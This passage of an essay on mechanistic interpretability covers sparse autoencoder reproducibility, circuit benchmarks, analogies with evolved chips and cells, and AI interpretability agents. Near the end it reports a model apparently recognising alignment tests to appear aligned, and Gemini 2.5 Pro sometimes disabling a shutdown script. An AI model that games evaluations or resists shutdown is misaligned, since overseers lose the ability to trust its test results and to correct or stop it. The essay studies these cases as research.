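Sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into features, have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two of them on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45°. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

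Many of the unshared features still had clear descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still not appear in the next run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a network's activity, rather than a list of the features the network "truly" uses.

Later work makes this less worrying. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and on average a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the layer's activity and predict the next token. The unstable ones mattered little individually and were more likely to respond to superficial things such as word fragments.

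Although the unstable features differed between runs, they also occupied much the same region of activity each time, just as two surveyors can map the same field using differently oriented axes. In such cases the region is a real property of the network, but the individual features depend partly on the method.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was almost as good as with 500 million, but in one model only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

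Even an untrained network can yield readable features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which highlighted words in other text really activated it. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, these judgments scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. When the researchers replaced the input with random noise, the scores fell nearly to chance.

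One possible reason is that text contains clear patterns, which a random network may pass along. Features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas those from trained networks became more varied in later layers. The averaged scores did not reflect this difference. So a high score shows that the descriptions fit the features, but not that the network learned those features or computes with them. This is less of a problem for studies that intervene on a model's features, such as the one where replacing Texas features with California features changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

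### When the other parts compensate

Interventions can mislead too, because the rest of the system responds to them. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and other components add 2 extra points when it is removed. Ablating it would then lower the score by only 1 point. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, who found this kind of self-repair in language models. When they ablated attention heads, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input.

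Ablating a part can make it look more important than it is. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region stops the song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover their song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream regions.

When one part of a system makes up for the loss of another, researchers can sometimes use this to learn how the parts work together. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues studied brain activity that predicts a mouse's next movement and occurs in both halves of the brain. When they briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. So either half could hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have revealed this, just as clamping single cells in the corner of Thompson's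 chip did too little harm to detect.

### Tests with a known right answer

AI researchers now build networks that contain a known algorithm, much as Jonas and Kording used a known processor. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes one way to do this. A programmer writes the algorithm in a special language, and a tool called Tracr converts it into a transformer's weights. Because these weights look unnatural, researchers then train a second network to do the same computation in the same places with more ordinary weights. InterpBench, a collection of such networks, lets researchers check whether an explanation method finds the right connections.

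*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on 16 of these networks. Missed connections made up between 72% and 81% of the methods' errors, so on this evidence a published circuit is more likely to be incomplete than to contain false connections.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a network with a known circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a false one. The best method scored 0.81, and random rankings scored 0.44. Measuring the exact effect of each connection separately scored only 0.28, possibly because the method was so slow that the researchers gave it fewer examples. It also ignores what happens when several connections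 change together.

For ordinary language models nobody has an answer key, so MIB measures faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer when activity from a different prompt replaces everything outside the circuit:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is the strength of the preference, and "nothing" means the researchers have replaced every component. If m is 4 for the whole model and 0 for nothing, a circuit with m = 4 scores 1. A circuit with m = 8 scores 2, because it leaves out parts of the model that weaken the preference.

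MIB combines the results for circuits of many sizes into two scores. CPR is the average of f, so overshooting improves it, whereas CMD is the average distance between f and 1, so overshooting worsens it.

In September 2026 the method from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score only about 1. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares the method with a rival on twelve combinations of model and task, using circuits made of whole components. The rival's scores for 1 − CMD add up to 9.1 and the leading method's to 1.0, where a perfect total is 12. The leading method is evidently good at finding parts that push a model towards the right answer, but its circuits are a poor guide to how the whole model behaves. *Matryoshka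 attribution* itself describes this weakness of CPR and proposes another measure, based on whether small circuits still choose the right answer.

Faithfulness scores can be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size that automated methods had found in language models. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. One cause is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the signals that reach the parts inside it. Restoring some of the original signals in 100 of these cases reversed the ranking in 96. Matching answers is also an imperfect standard, since a circuit can produce the model's answers through a different mechanism.

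MIB also tests claims about what features represent. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features record whether to carry a 1 in addition. If they do, copying their values from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Sparse autoencoder features did no better on these tests than ordinary units. The best results came from searching for directions that fitted the proposed algorithm. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from more flexible, non-linear methods. These methods can also fit a wrong hypothesis more easily, so their results need stricter checks.

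### Present, used, and what for

Hu and colleagues distinguish three claims that researchers often confuse. The weakest is that information is present, meaning that someone can read it from the system's activity. The next is that the system uses it. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people classify the object. The strongest claim is about a part's role, meaning what it does with the information. The finding that some transistors responded to brightness supports only the first claim. Jamming transistors showed that the processor uses some of them, but did not show that they belong to an adder.

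An explanation that assigns roles should pass several checks:

- **It predicts what will stay the same as well as what will change.** Barkai and Leibler's model of chemotaxis did both.
- **It predicts mistakes on new inputs.** Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did this for very long lists.
- **The same method finds nothing convincing where there is nothing to find.** Random weights are one such control. Drori's nonsense rule about "is" and "when" was another, and the circuit search failed it.
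- **It survives a change of method.** Researchers can repeat the analysis with new starting weights, different replacement signals, and parts removed together as well as singly. If only a region of activity or a general scheme stays the same, they should claim only that.
- **It beats a serious rival.** This requires an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. The test with Texas and California was one.

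## How far do the chip and the cell resemble a neural network?

Biologists have explained parts of the cell very well, while Thompson and Layzell never found their chip's timer. How well either result applies to neural networks depends on how closely the cell and the chip resemble them. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank asks how alike the circuits of biology and machine learning are, and answers, "Mostly, we do not know." He knows of nothing that forces organisms and machines to solve fairly simple problems with very different designs. But no theory predicts where their designs should differ, so he thinks researchers have to compare them case by case.

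### What an investigator can see

Neural networks are much easier to measure and experiment on than the chip or the cell. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. They can also copy a network and rerun it with one number changed. Thompson and Layzell sometimes stopped their circuit from working just by bringing a signal out to a pin, and biologists have to destroy a cell to measure all its messenger RNA.

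A network therefore can't have a timer hidden in a physical quantity that nobody can measure, as the chip did. The paper describes the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning as "not opacity, but complexity". Complexity is still a serious obstacle. Jonas and Kording had complete access to their simulated processor, but they learned little about how it computes from the standard methods of neuroscience.

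Access to a network's internals also explains less than it used to, because many language models now work as agents. They choose words partly at random, call other programs and react to the results, so a single run of the network explains only a small part of what they do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) lists this among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still seems far off.

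### A linear network that wasn't linear

A neural network is built from arithmetic, which is much more predictable than silicon. But computers round their numbers, and this rounding once allowed an evolved network to do something that its diagram appeared to rule out.

Each unit of an ordinary network applies a simple nonlinear function to its sum. A "deep linear network" has no such functions, so it should be no more capable than a single layer. For example, if one layer doubles its input and the next triples it, a single layer that multiplies by six has the same effect.

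OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an exception. The network used 32-bit numbers, and the smallest positive number in the normal version of that format is 2^−126, or about 10^−38. The software turned most results smaller than this into zero. If m is that smallest number, then

(2.5m − 1.6m) + m = 0 + m = m,

2.5m + (−1.6m + m) = 2.5m + 0 = 2.5m.

The exact answer is 1.9m both times, but 0.9m and −0.6m are so small that they are rounded to zero. So rounding at this scale is a crude nonlinear function.

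The researchers shrank the network's activity to this scale and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. Gradient descent couldn't exploit the rounding because the software that computes the slopes treats the arithmetic as exact, so they used evolution strategies, a method that estimates the slopes by randomly changing the weights and scoring the results. The evolved network got 96.7% of new digits right, compared with 92% for a linear network trained by gradient descent.

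Like Thompson's circuit, this network relies on a property of its medium that its diagram doesn't show. But an analyst who suspects that rounding is responsible can look up the rounding rules, print every number before and after, and reproduce the effect on any machine that rounds the same way, while Thompson and Layzell could do none of this for their timer.

Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a network that relies on rounding. The researchers chose a scale where rounding matters, and the gradients used in training don't capture its effect. Engineers often run language models with fewer bits per number than in training and lose little performance, which would be surprising if the models relied on fine details of rounding. So the chip's most mysterious feature is a poor reason for pessimism about understanding neural networks.

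### Damage, noise and changing conditions

Organisms have to function despite injuries, mutations and changing surroundings. Sexual reproduction also reshuffles their genes, so a gene that helps only in combination with one other gene is often separated from it. Thompson's algorithm also swapped sections between circuits, but it tested every circuit on the same patch of silicon and at about the same temperature.

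Some training methods apply similar pressures. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its inventors, has compared it to sexual reproduction, because a unit can't rely on other units that may be switched off. However, many large language models are trained without it.

A more general pressure comes from the training steps themselves. Suppose a weight is a distance d from its best value, and the loss nearby is ½hd², where h is the curvature (how sharply the loss bends). One step of gradient descent changes d to

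(1 − ηh) × d,

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves d at every step. A curvature of 30 doubles it and reverses its sign, so the weight can't settle there. Real networks are more complicated, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that larger steps and smaller random samples of data do favour low curvature. Small changes to the weights then do little harm, much as Thompson thought his population had drifted towards designs that most mutations would not damage.

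It's less clear that low curvature helps anyone understand the network. In cells, robustness narrowed the choice of designs only when biologists could define a demanding function that the design had to preserve. Low curvature protects whatever the network computes, whether or not that computation is simple.

Robustness can make analysis harder. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. Nanda's team lists self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a missing one, among the main obstacles to fully reverse-engineering it.

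Varied data is probably the most helpful of these pressures. Thompson's circuit had to handle only two tones, so it could succeed just by measuring how long the input stayed high. A language model is trained on a vast range of text, and a trick that works for one kind of sentence may fail on another.

Varied data may also lead different networks to similar solutions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species facing the same problem evolve similar solutions. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their representations also become more like those of vision models. If that holds widely, explaining one network would give researchers a good start on explaining another. But the apparent convergence depends heavily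 on how researchers measure similarity.

### Random wiring that works

Frank's main example is a reason to doubt that wiring is the best place to look for an explanation. A reservoir network has random connections that never change. If x is the list of its nodes' activities and u is the latest input, each step replaces x with

(1 − α)x + α tanh(Wx + Vu),

where W and V are fixed tables of random weights, tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how quickly the nodes respond. Because the nodes feed back into one another, their activity keeps traces of earlier inputs, just as ripples on a pond carry information about the stones that caused them.

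Frank built one with 20 nodes and about 60% of the possible connections missing, and fed it the sum of three sine waves. The only part he fitted was a formula that combined the nodes' activities to predict the input a short time ahead. With a penalty on large coefficients, the formula used seven of the nodes and predicted well. Without the penalty, it used all 20 and the fit was nearly perfect.

It makes no sense to ask what one of those random connections is for, but the network as a whole is easy to explain, because feedback stores the recent past and the formula extracts what is useful. Frank suggests that evolution may sometimes start with a random network like this, and that selection may later be too weak to make it more orderly.

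Frank expects bacteria to have the neatest circuits, since selection works better in their large populations and small cells have little room for surplus proteins. Multicellular organisms probably have the most random wiring. If he is right, *E. coli*, which provided much of Alon's evidence, is unusually favourable to understanding even among living things.

An ordinary neural network isn't a reservoir, because training adjusts all of its weights. But it usually has many more weights than it needs, and ordinary training doesn't penalise surplus connections. Many of its individual connections may well have no clear purpose, even where its overall computation is orderly.

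### Size, and knowing what to look for

Neural networks are much harder to understand than the chip because they are so much larger. Chinchilla has nearly 39 million weights for every bit in Thompson's design. There would be less to work out if networks reused parts, but the evidence for reuse comes mostly from narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

An even more important difference may be that nobody can say in advance what a language model's parts should do. Thompson knew that his circuit separated two tones, and biologists had watched bacteria adapt before they looked for the mechanism. We know that a language model is trained to predict the next token, but this doesn't tell us which jobs that involves. Many of those jobs are hard to define. As *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes, people train networks to tell dogs from cats precisely because they can't write down a function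 that does it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a task they already understand, as Nanda did with modular addition. They then have a good chance of explaining how the network does that task, but they miss anything else it does that nobody thought to ask about.

### Should researchers try to understand everything?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think these difficulties make the whole approach a mistake. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. In such systems, behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions and may have no short explanation. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and a network's decisions may be similarly hard to explain.

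AI Frontiers also lists methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021 researchers found a unit in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but when they tried a different collection of text, it responded to another kind. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

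Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for working from the top down, by studying patterns of activity spread across many units. Researchers can detect, strengthen or suppress these patterns without knowing the mechanism behind them.

The record of failures is a good reason for caution, though Hendrycks and Hiscott's article appeared in May 2025, before the sparse transformers and much of the work on dividing up weights. Their comparison with the weather is less convincing, because cells also depend on huge numbers of interactions and biologists have still found mechanisms in them that predict what will happen. A top-down description also leaves out detail, so their objection that summaries lose rare cases applies equally to it.

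Leo Gao thinks full understanding is worth pursuing even though it might be impossible. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares it to a debugger, a tool that shows programmers what their code is doing at each step. Without one, they must print a few values at a time and guess. Seeing the mechanism would be especially useful when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be behaving well only to hide its aims. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from today's, and researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

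As evidence of progress, Gao cites a circuit from 2022 for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. It contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total. The sparse transformers use only about half a dozen channels and units for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. This is a big improvement, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained the sparse models to be readable. Gao hopes to build a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use the lessons to build a readable GPT-2.

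One strict test would be to replace a network's real activity with the activity an explanation predicts, and see whether the network performs as well. Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests his field can devise. He takes this as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure progress, though it also shows how far away full understanding is.

A commenter on Gao's post objected that no person could hold all the detail in a large model. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't fully solve this, because something elsewhere in the network might invalidate the answer. The objection is serious, but people don't always need every detail to rule something out. Thompson and Layzell ruled out a gradual build-up of abnormal activity in their chip's gates just from the fact that the gates keep returning to a fixed state. A language model has no obvious equivalent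 of that fixed state.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer models completely but now prefers whatever understanding helps with a particular task. Their main example is a steering vector used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When researchers used the vector to suppress this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

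Sometimes the team doesn't need to look inside the network. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

These results are useful, and they took far less work than a full explanation would. But a method can succeed on today's test and fail on the problem that matters. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they should lie. Gao would say this is why researchers need to know the mechanism. Nanda's team replies that such knowledge should also have to prove useful on practical tasks, and describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. How much the two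 sides disagree depends on whether partial methods will keep working on future models, which nobody can test yet.

### A more hopeful claim from 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had been pessimistic himself, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had misread its early evidence. One famous unit in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now thinks the unit was responding to a V shape that both share.

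He also blames much of the disorder in that network on its architecture. In a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He now believes people can understand most units even in models with trillions of weights.

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Christopher Potts, who is generally hopeful about interpretability, considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's mechanisms.

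Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because knowing what each unit responds to is very different from knowing how all the units work together. The InceptionV1 result is still encouraging. If a better architecture can remove so much of the disorder, optimisation alone doesn't make networks unreadable. But the result would be stronger evidence if the same judgements failed on a network with random weights, since random transformers scored well on automated tests of their features.

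### If AI does the analysis

Cammarata wants AI agents to run many of the experiments. This could save researchers across the field a lot of time, because explaining one small circuit has often taken them days or months.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of network circuits that other researchers had already explained. The agent proposed several hypotheses about each component, designed experiments and revised its ideas. On six tasks, its explanations were competitive with the experts'. However, a simpler system that read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own did about as well.

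The published answers were also a poor test. The agent seemed to have memorised at least one of them and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the experts' explanations were doubtful too. They had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 small networks with known algorithms. The best version of their agent chose the right label, out of five, for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The version that best described each network's overall task was right 83% of the time, but no version scored above 0.59 out of 1 for its detailed descriptions of components.

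The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses. They more often went wrong when testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, and the best version correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components. In every case, the researchers had already told the agent which components to study.

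Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, and agents can already save researchers a lot of work. But a complete explanation could still require an enormous amount of computation. Haklay and colleagues report an average of about 14 tool calls per component. At that rate, explaining the 30 million features in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku would take over 400 million calls, not counting tests of how the features interact.

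Even if the cost falls far enough, the result might be millions of correct descriptions, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. People could still look up the few they needed to fix a particular fault. They could also test an explanation's predictions without understanding it, just as a computer can prove that one of Miller's multipliers is correct by trying every input. But a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so people would have to rely on AI to check that nothing important was missing.

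Haklay and colleagues propose one check that doesn't depend on a human answer. If two components do the same job, they should be interchangeable. Checks like this would help catch honest mistakes, but an AI analyst with the same hidden flaw as the model it studies would be harder to guard against. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that even if AI understands itself before we do, people will still need a theory they can follow unless they are willing to let AI police itself.
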